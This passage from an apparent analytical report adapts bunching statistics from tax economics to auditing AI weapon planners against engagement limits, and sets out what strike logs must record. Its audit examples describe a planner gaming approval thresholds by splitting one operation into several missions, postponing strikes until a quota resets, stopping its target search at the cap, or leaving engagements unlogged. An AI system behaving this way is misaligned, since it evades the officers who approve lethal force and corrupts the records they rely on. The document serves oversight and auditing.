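Kleven and Waseem faced this problem in Pakistan, where all the notches were at round incomes. Taxpayers reported multiples of 1,000 rupees more often than other amounts, and multiples of 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 more often still. Some incomes were round only when divided by twelve, since people think in monthly pay. Rounding was much stronger among people who reported their own income than among employees whose firms reported it, which suggested poor record-keeping.

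To account for heaping at round numbers, they added a term to the equation for each kind of round number, in both annual and monthly income, and let its size vary between income brackets. They estimated the size of each term from round incomes without a notch. The counterfactual then has spikes at round numbers, including one at the notch, and only the part of the heap above that spike counts as a response.

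For example, suppose the log has 40 more missions than the smooth curve predicts at 180 minutes, 40 more at 300 and 100 more at 240. If rounding adds as many missions at 240 as at the other two, it accounts for about 40 of the 100, and the other 60 or so may be due to the limit. In a simulated example by Mavrokonstantis, the same adjustment reduces the heap from 1.88 to 0.67 times the expected height. The method depends on finding comparable round numbers. If officers think of four hours as the natural length of a shift, 180 and 300 minutes are poor comparisons for 240.

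Huang shows that background mass makes the estimate less precise even when the auditor knows its size, because chance variation in the background adds to the variation in the heap. An unmodelled heap elsewhere in the histogram makes the excess look too small. If planners still cluster at an old limit of 16, for example, that bar pulls the curve up and lowers the estimated excess at 20. Mavrokonstantis's program lets the user add a separate term for such a bar.

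### Tests for a jump in the density

Simpler methods test only whether the distribution jumps at the threshold. They come from regression discontinuity studies, which compare cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as students who barely won a scholarship and students who barely missed it. The comparison fails if students can push their own scores over the cutoff, in which case there should be too many scores just above it and too few just below.

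McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed a test for such a jump. The researcher bins the data, smooths the histogram separately on each side of the cutoff and compares the two heights there. The researcher must choose a bin width and a bandwidth, which is the distance from the cutoff within which cases count.

*Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) removed the need for bins. Its method starts from the share of cases at or below each value. This share forms a rising curve when plotted against the value, and the slope of the curve is the density. The method fits a low-degree polynomial to the curve on each side of the cutoff and compares the two slopes at the cutoff. The null hypothesis is that the density approaches the same value from both sides. The test statistic is the difference between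 the two estimated densities divided by its standard error. The researcher has to choose only the bandwidth.

The test appeals to auditors because they don't have to guess the shape of the distribution across an excluded window. They need only assume that the density would otherwise have been continuous at the limit. But a jump doesn't show how many missions moved or how far. There can also be a large heap without a jump. The Danish heap, for example, spreads to both sides of the tax cutoff, so the density could be equally high just below and just above it. At a hard cap, the density falls to zero whether or not missions bunch below it, so a jump there is not evidence of bunching.

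A steep slope can also resemble a jump. *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018) proposes a test that avoids estimating the density and instead uses a count that is approximately binomial if there is no jump. But the paper notes that for any given sample, some smooth but very steep density looks the same as a discontinuous one. Heaps can also cause problems. In *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs* (2011), Barreca, Lindo and Waddell found in simulations that the usual diagnostics were poorly suited to detecting the bias that heaps introduce into regression-discontinuity studies.

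### Whole-number counts

Cattaneo and colleagues assume a continuous running variable with a smooth distribution. Minutes of operation come close to this if the log records seconds, but engagements are counted in whole numbers. Their curve of cumulative shares is a staircase, flat between whole numbers and vertical at each one, so it has no meaningful slope at the limit. The slope the program reports depends on how many steps fall within the bandwidth. A longer log doesn't help, because the counts in the new windows are also whole numbers.

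Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, designed a test for this case that uses only the bar at the threshold and its two neighbours. If the three counts would lie on a straight line without manipulation, the middle bar should hold a third of their total, and its count should follow a binomial distribution with a probability of 1/3.

Real distributions curve a little, so the user can set a number K that is, in effect, the largest fraction by which the expected count in the middle bar may differ from the average of its neighbours. According to Frandsen's program, *Tests for Manipulation of Discrete Running Variable*, the chance that an observation in the three bars falls in the middle one can then be anywhere from (1 − K)/(3 − K) to (1 + K)/(3 + K). With K = 0.1, the range is 31% to 35%. The program reports manipulation only if the count is implausible for every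 chance in that range.

In the invented log, the bars at 19, 20 and 21 contain 110, 162 and 20 windows. The expected count at 20 is a third of the total, or about 97, with a standard deviation of 8, so the actual count is about eight standard deviations too high. Curvature alone would explain this only if K were about 1.5. The auditor could also centre the test on 21, the first value that needs approval. The bars at 20, 21 and 22 contain 162, 20 and 30 windows, and about 71 would be expected at 21.

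Frandsen applied the test to votes on whether to unionise American workplaces. Close results favoured employers when Republicans controlled the National Labor Relations Board, which runs these elections, and favoured unions at other times. In a vote tally, as in an engagement count, one unit can decide which side of a threshold a case falls on.

The test shows that the middle bar is out of line with its neighbours, but it can't separate the effect of a limit from a preference for the number 20. It can also miss a heap that has spread over several bars. Suppose the bars at 19, 20 and 21 held 120, 90 and 60 windows where the trend predicts 80, 76 and 72. The bars at 19 and 20 would together hold 54 windows too many, but the test centred on 20 would detect no excess because the three bars lie on a straight line.

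### When the heap spreads out

Heaps spread when people or programs can't control the running variable exactly. Chetty and colleagues suggest this is why Danish wage earners cluster around the tax cutoff and not precisely at it. Mission lengths are hard to control too, and in the earlier example the planner's margin for delays produced the hump around 224 minutes.

A heap is harder to detect when it is spread out. In the invented log, 86 of the 124 extra windows are in a single bar. If the same 124 were spread evenly over twelve bars with an expected height of 80 each, every bar would gain about ten, hardly more than the chance variation of nine. Combining the twelve bars would make the excess easier to detect, but it would still be only 3.8 standard errors instead of 6.5, before any allowance for error in the curve.

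The standard remedy is to widen the excluded window until it covers the whole hump. The curve then has to span more missing data, and a low, broad hump may look like an ordinary feature of the distribution. An auditor can reduce the guesswork by using the planner's safety margin to work out where the hump should be before looking at the histogram, because it is easy to find a hump somewhere if the window is chosen afterward.

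Kubota and Sugasawa (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Threshold Manipulation*, model the spread directly. They developed their method for marketing, where a shop might reward customers who spend more than a set amount. Near the threshold, they treat the data as a mixture of two groups:

p(y) = π f(y) + (1 − π) g(y).

Here g is the spending distribution of customers whom the threshold does not affect, f is the spending distribution of those who adjust to it, and π is the share who adjust. The method first estimates g from spending well away from the threshold, using a flexible three-parameter curve common in work on incomes. It then holds g fixed and estimates π and f from spending near the threshold. It models f as a lopsided bell curve, so the peak can be a little off the threshold and one tail can be longer than the other. The estimation is Bayesian, so it combines the data with prior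 assumptions and returns a range of plausible values for each quantity.

A second version estimates many groups together, so that estimates for small groups also draw on data from the others. Kubota and Sugasawa simulated 100 groups of 50 to 300 customers each. When bunching was sparse and the groups differed widely, fitting the groups together instead of separately reduced the average error in the estimated effect on spending from 1.79 to 0.37. The joint version's 90% ranges contained the true value somewhat less often than they should, 88% of the time in that scenario and 84% in an easier one. The simulation also favours the method because the data came from a mixture of two groups. They compared the method only with an estimate based on the jump in density, so the results don't show whether the mixture outperforms the polynomial.

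They also applied the joint version to a month-long promotion with thresholds at 30,000, 50,000 and 70,000 yen. Customers whose spending the month before was below a threshold or slightly above it tended to spend more. Those who had spent far more than the threshold tended to cut back, which the paper tentatively attributes to the threshold acting as a reference point.

For a military log, the auditor would have to reverse the direction, because customers gain by going over their threshold and a planner gains by staying under its limit. This is easy because the bell curve can lean either way. The gap above a notch is harder to model, because where f is close to zero, the formula lowers the expected density by the same proportion at every value, but the gap in the invented log shrinks from 72% at 21 engagements to 17% at 24. The method is better suited to limits on duration or distance, where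 imperfect control blurs both the heap and the gap. Its joint version could be useful for comparing many small units that each have too few missions for a separate histogram.

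## What the excess cannot establish alone

The excess of 124 windows in the invented log is measured against the 240 that a straight line predicts at 18 to 20 engagements. Nobody can observe those 240, because the limit changed what the planner did near 20 engagements, so the auditor has to estimate them from the counts on either side. Economists disagree about how much one can infer from an excess measured this way.

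### One histogram, many responses

Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that any income distribution with some people exactly at a kink fits every positive elasticity, if nothing is assumed about how tastes for work vary across the population. They kept the standard model of a worker who weighs pay against effort. For any such income distribution and any positive elasticity, they construct a distribution of tastes, as smooth as the observed incomes, that would produce exactly those incomes. More data can't help, because the problem remains even when the income distribution is known perfectly.

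The earlier tax example shows why. The heap at 50,000 contained 680 people. If 40 people would have earned an income in each band of 100 just above the limit, the heap contains everyone from 17 bands, up to about 51,700, and the elasticity is 0.25. But 40 is the height of the histogram below the limit. The density just above the limit is unknown because the people who would have been there have moved. If it was 20 per band, the people in the heap came from about 34 bands and the elasticity is about 0.5. If it was 81 per band, they came from about 8 bands and the elasticity is about 0.125.

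The excess mass is the area under the counterfactual density over an interval of length θd, where d is the fall in the log of the share kept. The histogram gives the area and the tax schedule gives d, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, θ and the shape of the density inside the interval. Incomes above the kink don't determine either unknown, because in the model each has fallen by an amount that also depends on θ.

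Saez and Kleven reply that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval, so approximating it with a straight line should cause little error when the kink is small. Blomquist and colleagues call this circular because the interval's length is θd, so an analyst who doesn't know θ can't tell whether it is short. They make a similar objection to the polynomial, whose values inside the excluded window are also extrapolated.

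Notches are a partial exception because the gap above the heap is a second measurement, although the heap's size is as ambiguous as at a kink. Bertanha and colleagues prove that if everyone has the same elasticity and nobody faces frictions, the width of the empty range determines the elasticity whatever the counterfactual looks like. In the earlier example of a 1,000 charge, an empty range from 50,000 to 56,300 would imply an elasticity of 0.25. However, Blomquist and colleagues note that this inference depends heavily on the assumed form of preferences and that real data rarely contain an empty range. The invented log doesn't contain one either, since 140 windows remain at 21 to 24 engagements.

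The next table shows the ambiguity in that log by comparing the straight line with a second counterfactual that has a bump at 20 and a dip after it, as might happen if a drone team usually loaded twenty munitions. Both counterfactuals match every count in the log outside the excluded range and the log's total of 504 windows inside it.

| Engagements in the window | Observed | Straight line | Curve with a bump |
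|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 92 | 84 | 88 |
| 19 | 110 | 80 | 100 |
| 20 (the limit) | 162 | 76 | 112 |
| 21 | 20 | 72 | 56 |
| 22 | 30 | 68 | 48 |
| 23 | 40 | 64 | 48 |
| 24 | 50 | 60 | 52 |
| Windows that moved | | 124 | 64 |
| Engagements missing from the record | | 286 | 122 |

The second curve implies that the limit moved about half as many windows and removed less than half as many engagements. The heap and the gap balance exactly under both curves, so their balance doesn't show which curve is right. The two estimates differ by 60 windows, nearly three times the standard error of 22 calculated earlier, so a report that gave only the standard error would leave out the larger source of doubt, which is the choice of curve.

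### Ranges instead of a single figure

Most replies to this result replace the single estimate with the range of responses that remain possible under a weaker assumption. Bertanha and colleagues limit how steeply the counterfactual density can rise or fall. This restricts how high or low the density can go inside the interval, and therefore how long the interval can be.

In the tax example, suppose the density is equally high on both sides of the kink. If the density can change by at most 10% of that height for each 1% of income, the formula gives an elasticity between 0.23 and 0.28. If it can change by 20%, the range is 0.22 to 0.32. At 30%, the lower bound is 0.21 but there is no upper bound. The density could then fall to zero inside the interval, so the people in the heap could have come from any distance.

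The auditor has to choose the maximum slope because the data can't reveal it inside the interval. Bertanha and colleagues suggest starting with the steepest slope outside the interval and recalculating the bounds for values up to about twice that. This shows whether the impossibility result matters much in a given case. For unmarried self-employed Americans near a tax-credit kink, their estimates differed little between methods. For married ones, Saez's method gave an estimate of 0.77, but the lower bound under a cautious slope limit was 0.48, and a model that used other information about the taxpayers gave 0.55.

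Blomquist and colleagues instead assume that the density of tastes inside the interval stays between its values at the two edges. They applied this assumption to American married couples in the 1960s, at the income where the tax rate rose from zero to an average of 16%.

| Range left out on each side of the kink | Saez's method | Polynomial | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 to 0.144 |
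| 2,000 dollars | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 to 0.385 |
| 3,000 dollars | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 to 0.908 |
| 4,000 dollars | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 to 1.516 |

The single estimates triple or quadruple as the excluded range widens, and the widest bounds allow anything from no response to a very large one. This is a hard case because the income distribution rose steeply around the kink, so its height differed a lot between the two edges of the range. Bounds would usually be tighter on a flatter part of a distribution. An auditor can expect more trouble where the distribution of operations rises or falls steeply around the limit.

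Goff (2026), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, drops the assumption that everyone responds equally and estimates the average response among those who bunch. One of his restrictions, that the density only falls beyond the limit, is easy to defend in many settings. The density there then can't exceed its height at the limit, so the 680 taxpayers must have come from at least 17 bands. This gives a lower bound on the response but no upper bound. To get both, he assumes bi-log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of the share of cases below each value and the logarithm of the share above it both curve downwards. Many familiar distributions have this property, but one with two well-separated peaks may not.

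Goff checked the assumption against distributions in 27 published bunching papers and found that it usually held. The failures were often small, but they occurred mainly where the choice variable was not an amount of money. Military operations are likewise measured in engagements, minutes or kilometres rather than money, and planners may group their work into batches. An auditor should therefore test the assumption on a comparable log before relying on it. Goff's approach also covers notches and heaps that spread around the limit, but with wider bounds.

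Some researchers keep the single estimate and state the assumptions it requires. In a 2025 paper that Huang summarises, Song assumes that the counterfactual density is analytic, meaning that its shape over one stretch determines its shape everywhere. The visible parts then determine the hidden part. Song also develops weaker versions that give ranges and allow for error in the polynomial. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) instead takes the hidden shape from a group that doesn't face the kink and adjusts it with a few estimated parameters. This requires data from outside the histogram.

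### Two claims that need different evidence

An auditor needs only a modest assumption to conclude that the limit caused some of the heap. For a continuous quantity such as minutes, the assumption is that there would be no spike at that value without the limit. Blomquist and colleagues accept this inference for kinks. If tastes vary continuously, there would be no heap if nobody responded to the kink, so a heap proves that the elasticity is above zero.

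Engagements come in whole numbers, so the auditor has to assume how much neighbouring bars could have differed without the limit. Suppose no bar would have been more than twice as high as the next. The log has 162 windows at 20 engagements and 20 at 21, an eightfold drop. If the drop would have been at most twofold without the limit, the limit must have moved at least about 40 windows. An auditor who accepts the twofold rule can therefore conclude, without fitting a curve, that the limit had an effect, provided chance can't explain the drop.

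The excess alone cannot show that the planner responds strongly to the limit. The same twofold rule permits a counterfactual with 44, 40 and 60 windows at 18, 19 and 20 engagements, and 100, 110, 90 and 60 at 21, 22, 23 and 24, in which case the limit moved 220 windows. The number of windows moved could therefore be anywhere from about 40 to at least 220, and only a narrower assumption about the counterfactual's shape would reduce that range. To convert the number into a measure of how much the planner will give up to avoid asking for approval, the auditor also needs a model of the planner's choices and an estimate of frictions.

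The weaker claim can justify pulling the records of the 162 windows at the limit, or asking the developer how the software counts strikes. A commander needs the stronger claim to predict how many more strikes would follow if the limit rose from 20 to 25, and an inspector needs it to rank forces by how hard they push against their limits. A unit in a busy sector may have many windows that would have reached 21 or 22 engagements, so even a small reluctance to request approval would produce a large excess. A quieter unit could have the same excess because it is willing to give up far more engagements to avoid requesting approval.

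### Few cases at the threshold

Huang, whose preprint of October 2026 supplied the warning about heaps of only a few cases, also works out how precise an estimate can be. Let n be the number of independent cases, d the size of the incentive at the kink and γ the share of cases at the threshold for unrelated reasons. The precision index is

A = nd²/(γ + d).

The formula compares the share of cases that bunch because of the incentive, which is roughly proportional to d, with chance variation in the total share at the threshold, which is roughly the square root of (γ + d)/n. Dividing that variation by d gives the typical error in the elasticity, about 1/√A apart from constants.

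For example, a log might have 2,000 cases and d = 0.05, so each unit past the limit brings the planner about 5% less than each unit before it. Without background mass, the index is 5/0.05, or 100. If 10% of cases would be at the threshold anyway, the index falls to 5/0.15, or about 33, and the typical error rises by about 73%. Restoring the index to 100 would take 6,000 cases.

A longer log reduces the sampling error but not the error that comes from the hidden shape of the counterfactual. Huang shows that this second error shrinks as the incentive gets smaller, provided the analyst can put bounds on both the elasticity and how fast the density changes. That gives some support to Saez and Kleven on the use of small kinks. But a smaller kink also moves fewer cases, so the sampling error grows as the other error shrinks. An auditor usually has to work with the limit the army set, whereas economists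 can sometimes choose among kinks of different sizes.

When no case bunches, the usual 95% confidence interval misses any positive response. If two cases are expected to bunch, the chance of seeing none is e⁻², or about 14%, so in large samples the interval can contain the true response at most about 86% of the time. In Huang's simulations, this coverage was 85% to 87% with about two expected bunchers and 17% to 19% with an average of 0.2.

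Huang's alternative intervals had coverage above 99% in the main simulations, but they were often too wide to be useful. Huang allowed elasticities from 0.1 to 2, a range of 1.9. With 1,000 cases, of which about 36 bunched, the intervals were 1.45 wide on average. With 20,000 cases and about 717 bunchers, they were still 0.39 wide. In another simulation, about 502 of 5,000 cases were at the threshold, but only two were there because of the incentive. The usual interval had good coverage, but the alternative one spanned nearly the whole range, so even many cases at a limit can provide almost no information about the response to it.

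These results apply to exact kinks, where every responding case stops exactly at the threshold. They assume independent cases and don't cover notches such as an approval rule, or diffuse clustering such as the hump around 224 minutes. So an auditor can't use the index to calculate how precise an estimate from the invented log is. The warning about small counts is more general, because the chance of seeing no cases when two are expected doesn't depend on the kind of limit. The preprint is new, and Huang discloses that he used an AI system to help construct and check the proofs, so the more elaborate theorems deserve independent checking.

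### Repeated operations under the same limit

The curve-fitting method assumes that a notch affects only the part of the distribution near it. Marx shows that this assumption can fail when the same people face the same notch year after year. Suppose workers usually get a percentage raise, and some turn it down to stay below an income limit for a benefit. Their next raise starts from a lower salary, so their incomes stay lower even in years when they would otherwise have been far above the limit. Over time, the distribution becomes too high everywhere below the limit and too low everywhere above it. A curve fitted through those distant parts then gives a distorted counterfactual.

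Marx measured the error with simulated incomes based on an American household survey. In each of 10,000 samples of 100,000 households, a notch at $40,000 cost anyone above it $1,000 for one year and then disappeared. Nobody had a reason to bunch the following year, so a test at the 5% level should have found bunching in about 5% of samples, and it did when each year's income was independent of earlier bunching. When bunchers' later incomes grew from the reduced level, the test based on the heap found bunching in 16% of samples and the test based on the gap in 36%. When bunchers had only postponed income until the next year, the rates were 29% and 20%.

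A planner's counts could fall or rise after a window held at 20 engagements. Later counts fall if the planner sets the pace of operations from its own recent record, and the next window's count rises if it carries unfinished strikes forward.

Marx's solution, dynamic bunching estimation, compares changes instead of levels. In a planner's log, a rise of six engagements from one window to the next would take the count from 15 to 21, just over the limit, or from 10 to 16, which is still under it. If counts rise by six after 5% of windows with 10 engagements but after only 2% of windows with 15, the limit appears to have stopped 60% of the rises that would have crossed it. This assumes that such a rise would otherwise be equally common from both starting points. Marx relaxes this assumption by letting the frequency vary smoothly with the starting level, and suggests checking the method at false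 notches, which are thresholds where no rule applies.

In Marx's simulations with dependent incomes, this method falsely detected bunching at about the intended rate. An earlier version of his study found that the standard method overstated bunching by a factor of two or three for American charities near a reporting threshold. That version also offers a check for auditors who have no record of the order of events. They can leave out the region near the limit, fit separate curves to the counts below and above it, and see whether the curves meet at the limit. Among the charities, the break between the curves grew over most of the period, but yearly bunching estimates did not show the change.

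Correlated windows can carry much less information than independent ones. If the correlation between neighbouring windows is 0.5 and halves with each further window, 2,000 windows give about as precise an estimate of the average as 667 independent ones. Standard errors rise by about 73%, so the excess in the invented log falls from 5.7 standard errors to about 3.3.

For broader questions, the number of independent cases may be even smaller. A thousand windows from one planner can show in detail how it behaves in one sector, but they all come from one piece of software with one scoring formula. If an inspector wants to know whether planners of a certain type generally stay just below their limits, those windows count as roughly one case. Fifty drone units running the same version don't add fifty independent cases either, because a quirk in the code will appear in all their logs.

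### When an auditor runs a thousand tests

An army that audits 50 units against five numerical limits every quarter runs 1,000 tests a year. Suppose the limit has a real effect in 20 of them, and each test uses the 5% significance level and has a 60% chance of detecting a real effect. The auditor can expect 12 correct flags, plus 49 false ones from the 5% of the other 980 tests that produce a flag by chance. About 20% of the 61 flags are correct, so any given flag is probably a false alarm.

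The false-alarm rate is 5% only if the test is valid. If serial dependence raised it to 16%, as in Marx's simulation, the 980 tests would produce about 157 false alarms. Auditors also run more tests than they report if they try several polynomials or excluded ranges and keep the most striking result. They should choose the polynomial and excluded range before they see the log.

A stricter threshold removes most false alarms but also misses most real cases. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each test must reach a level of 0.005%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the year to at most 5%. But an effect that a one-sided test at the 5% level detects 60% of the time would pass the stricter test only about 2% of the time, so the auditor would expect to find fewer than one of the 20 real cases. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected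 share of false alarms among the flags, is less strict. It suits an audit better because a few wasted inquiries are acceptable, but it doesn't strengthen weak evidence.

Repeating the test on new data works better if the auditor can wait. Suppose the 61 flagged cases are tested again next quarter and the real effects persist. About 7 of the 12 real cases and 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms would be flagged again. The auditor would miss about 5 real cases but could trust most of the remaining flags. But retesting only removes false alarms that arose by chance. A heap caused by a standard load of twenty munitions would be flagged every time the test was repeated.

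### Why a null result does not clear a planner

In the same example, the first round of tests misses 8 of the 20 real cases, and an auditor who treated every unflagged unit as cleared would clear all 8. An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis that there is no heap and rejects it only if the log provides strong evidence against it. A short or noisy log rarely does, so a force could pass by keeping poor records.

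Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin, the smallest excess that would matter, and starts from the hypothesis that the true excess is at least that large. The planner passes only if the log contradicts this hypothesis. In practice, the auditor calculates a one-sided 95% upper limit for the excess and checks whether it is below the margin. (The general form of the method uses two such tests, one in each direction, but here only an excess matters.)

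Suppose another log of 2,000 windows has an excess of 10, with the same standard error of 22. The excess is less than half a standard error, so it is not statistically significant in an ordinary test. Its upper limit is 10 + 1.645 × 22, or about 46 windows, so the planner passes if the margin is 60 windows (3% of the log) but fails if it is 40, despite the ordinary test's result. If correlation between windows raises the standard error to 38, the upper limit rises to about 73 and the planner fails at either margin.

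For a planner with no true excess to have an 80% chance of passing, the margin must be about 2.5 standard errors, which is 55 windows in a log of 2,000, or 2.7%. Testing for an excess of half that percentage would require a log about four times as long. The auditor should base the margin on the purpose of the rule and set it before looking at the data, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that gives the desired answer.

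The upper limit also has to include uncertainty about the counterfactual. If the auditor can't rule out a curve that would raise the estimated excess by 60 windows, the difference between the two curves in the earlier table, the upper limit rises from 46 to 106. A planner that passed the 60-window margin under the straight line would then fail. Collecting more windows of the same kind wouldn't remove this uncertainty.

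Passing a bunching test shows only that a planner's records contain no large cluster of missions near the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 engagements per mission, and the planner divides an operation of 40 engagements into four recorded missions of ten each. The test would not detect the split, because it checks for an excess near the limit and all four entries are far below it.

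## What the log must record

In the last example, an operation of 40 engagements passed the test as four missions of ten because nothing in the log connected the missions. An auditor who could see that the missions had a common target would have added them up. How much a bunching test can find therefore depends on what engineers chose to store long before the audit.

| What the log should hold | What an auditor cannot test without it |
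|---|---|
| Exact time and place of every engagement | Whether the recorded count or duration is right |
| Limit in force during planning, and any later change | Where a heap should be |
| Start and end of each counting window | Whether engagements moved across a boundary |
| Who or what selected each target, and any exemption claimed | Whether the limit applied to that engagement |
| Engagements refused, dropped or postponed | Whether the planner did less or did it later |
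| Approval requests, with times and answers | Whether the planner or an officer stopped at the limit |
| Planner's version and settings | Whether one program or several produced the heap |
| Targets detected and munitions carried | Whether the planner had reason and means to go further |
| Target, purpose and parent operation | Whether several entries are parts of one operation |

### Why a count and a limit are not enough

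The log must record the running variable exactly near the limit. If the software rounds mission lengths to the nearest quarter of an hour, missions of 235 and 245 minutes both appear as 240, and the auditor can't tell which one broke the limit. The log must also record the raw events behind each count. If it includes the time of each strike, an auditor can recount the engagements without the rule that merges strikes less than thirty seconds apart, and check whether the counts still bunch at twelve.

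The log must record the limit for each window, because limits change. Suppose the limit was 12 in half of the windows and 16 in the rest. An auditor who knows which limit applied to each window can subtract it from that window's count, so that zero marks the limit in every window. Without that field, the heap at 12 contains only half of the affected windows, and the heap at 16 distorts the fitted curve. The log should also keep the old limit when an officer raises it. If the software overwrites 12 with 16, a window with 14 engagements appears to have stopped two short of its limit, when it went two past the original one.

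Exact times also let the auditor count the engagements in every six-hour span, whenever it starts, and not only in the army's own windows. Twelve strikes between 05:00 and 06:00 and twelve more between 06:00 and 07:00 fill two windows to the limit, but they add up to 24 strikes in two hours. The auditor can also compare the first half hour after a full window with the first half hour after a window that ended at ten or eleven strikes. Both follow busy periods, so a much higher count after the full windows suggests that the planner was delaying strikes until the quota reset.

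A list of postponed engagements is the most direct way to find out whether the planner delayed some to stay under a limit, provided each one keeps the same identifier until the planner carries it out or drops it. The list is even more useful at a hard cap, where the histogram doesn't show how many engagements the planner would have carried out without the cap. If a window ended at a cap of twelve with three eligible engagements left over, that number is fifteen. But a planner that stops searching once it reaches the cap will leave a short list or none, so the log must also record whether the search was completed.

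The log must record approval requests and replies so that an auditor can tell whether the planner or an officer stopped further engagements. Suppose that in 40 of the 130 windows at twelve engagements, the planner asked for more and an officer refused. Those 40 windows reflect the officer's judgement, and the rule worked as intended. The auditor can also use the times of request and reply to work out how long a planner usually has to wait, which is a large part of the disadvantage of crossing the limit.

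A rule like the one in the December 2025 draft, which covered engagements that a system undertakes autonomously, is also hard to apply because a weapon may be autonomous only some of the time. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) points out that lethal autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that a person otherwise operates remotely. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes loitering munitions that may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during use. If the count stops at twelve because an operator took over, the log should show who selected each later target and how long that person had to decide. The time matters because an operator who approved five targets in five seconds probably didn't meaningfully select them.

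The planner can also change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that models advising commanders may drift over time in ways that operators cannot detect. If a heap appears only after an update in the twentieth week, pooling the whole year's data will dilute it and lead the auditor to blame the wrong version. A version number is enough if the software stays fixed between releases, but if it keeps learning in the field, the army has to save regular copies of the model and its scoring weights. An auditor would also need these copies to replay the planner's decisions.

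Finally, the log must record how many suitable targets the sensors detected and how many munitions each team carried, so the auditor can tell whether the team could have done more. If the sensors detected only twelve suitable targets in 50 of the 130 windows, the limit didn't constrain the planner in those 50. Nor did it constrain the planner when a team set out with only twelve munitions. Both figures should come from outside the planner where possible, such as from a separate surveillance system and the depot's issue records, because a planner that has reached its quota may also stop looking for targets.

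### One operation, several entries

The log must link related entries so that reviewers can see when one operation has been split to stay under a limit. For example, if an officer must approve any mission of more than 20 engagements, an operation of 30 against a fuel depot could be logged as two missions of 15, neither of which would need approval.

| How the auditor groups the engagements | Size of each entry | Entries above 20 |
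|---|---|---|
| The operation as it took place | 30 | 1 |
| By mission number | 15 and 15 | 0 |
| By target | 30 | 1 |

Grouping by target restores the total, and the auditor can then check whether an officer approved it.

The closest evidence that a log should record more than the limited quantity comes from public procurement. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), Ján Palguta and Filip Pertold studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms could bid for contracts below certain values. Contracts piled up just under the new thresholds, and firms with anonymous owners were more likely to win them. The contract values alone showed that officials responded to the thresholds, but the researchers needed ownership data to suggest that some of the response might be favouritism.

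A cluster of contract values just under a limit could still come from smaller purchases, low estimates or split purchases, so procurement rules and audits group related contracts together. The European Union's 2014 procurement directive forbids buyers to split a purchase to avoid its rules unless they have objective reasons, and it generally counts the lots of a single purchase together. *Auditing and Investigating the Internal Control of Government Purchase Card Programs* (2003), a guide from the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the United States Congress, tells auditors to search for groups of purchases from one seller that together exceed the single-purchase limit. They can do this because every payment record already names the buyer, the seller and the date, but a strike log has equivalent fields only if someone designs them in.

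Totals by target can also be misleading. An army may attack a depot again because the first attack failed, or two units may attack it under separate orders. To allow for this, the auditor can compare targets on either side of the limit. Suppose that 12 of the targets engaged 16 to 20 times within a day appear under more than one mission number, compared with 55 of those engaged 21 to 25 times. Larger targets need more repeat attacks, so a gradual rise would be unremarkable, but a jump from 12 to 55 where the approval rule begins is much harder to explain by target size.

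The totals also help to separate the possible responses. Planners who simply do less leave a gap just above 20 in the histograms of both missions and targets. If they split operations instead, the gap remains for missions but fills in for targets. Misreporting leaves both gaps, because an unlogged engagement is missing from every total. The auditor therefore needs outside evidence to tell misreporting from a real reduction.

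An operation may be split across different targets. Strikes on a bridge, a ferry and a pontoon may all serve to stop one river crossing, and only a record of purpose connects them. But purpose is a matter of judgement, and planning software that writes its own mission descriptions could describe one operation in three ways. It is safer to link the strikes by the number of the order that people issued before the software began to plan. Another possible link is the group of targets. In the machine-generated United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair of the UN expert group explains that a "specific group of targets" in the final report means a group that the personnel themselves determined, such as a formation they had identified. An army could give each such group a number and attach it to every strike that followed.

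An auditor also has to decide how far apart in time two strikes can be and still count as one operation. With too short an interval, the auditor may miss operations that were split up, but a longer one may combine unrelated strikes on a target that the army attacks every week. As with postponed strikes, the right choice depends on the purpose of the limit.

### What present rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sets out American policy on such weapons. The department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version.

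Some requirements in the 2023 directive are close to fields in the table. Weapons must complete engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator. AI in weapons must also follow the department's ethical principles, including one on traceability that requires auditable methods, data sources and design documentation. These duties mostly concern how engineers build and test a system. An army could meet them without recording each engagement together with the limit that applied to it.

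The UN text offers less. The final report of September 2026 no longer refers to traceability, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that it is non-binding. Presenting it to the Review Conference's preparatory committee, the chair said that it contains measures on responsibility and accountability. In the December draft by the GGE on LAWS, these included effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. This duty gives states a reason to keep records, since investigators can do little without them. But the draft did not mention logs, and a window that stops at twelve engagements is not an incident, so a state that recorded only suspected violations would lack the data for a histogram.

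The draft also called for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. Those reviews would give an auditor a dated list of major changes to the planner, even if the log had no version field.

### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

All of these fields lose their value if someone can edit them before the audit. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, 2013) proposes that states keep the records themselves and use cryptographic hashes to make tampering evident. The proposal was designed for a ban on autonomous weapons, so the records were meant to prove that a person had decided on each attack.

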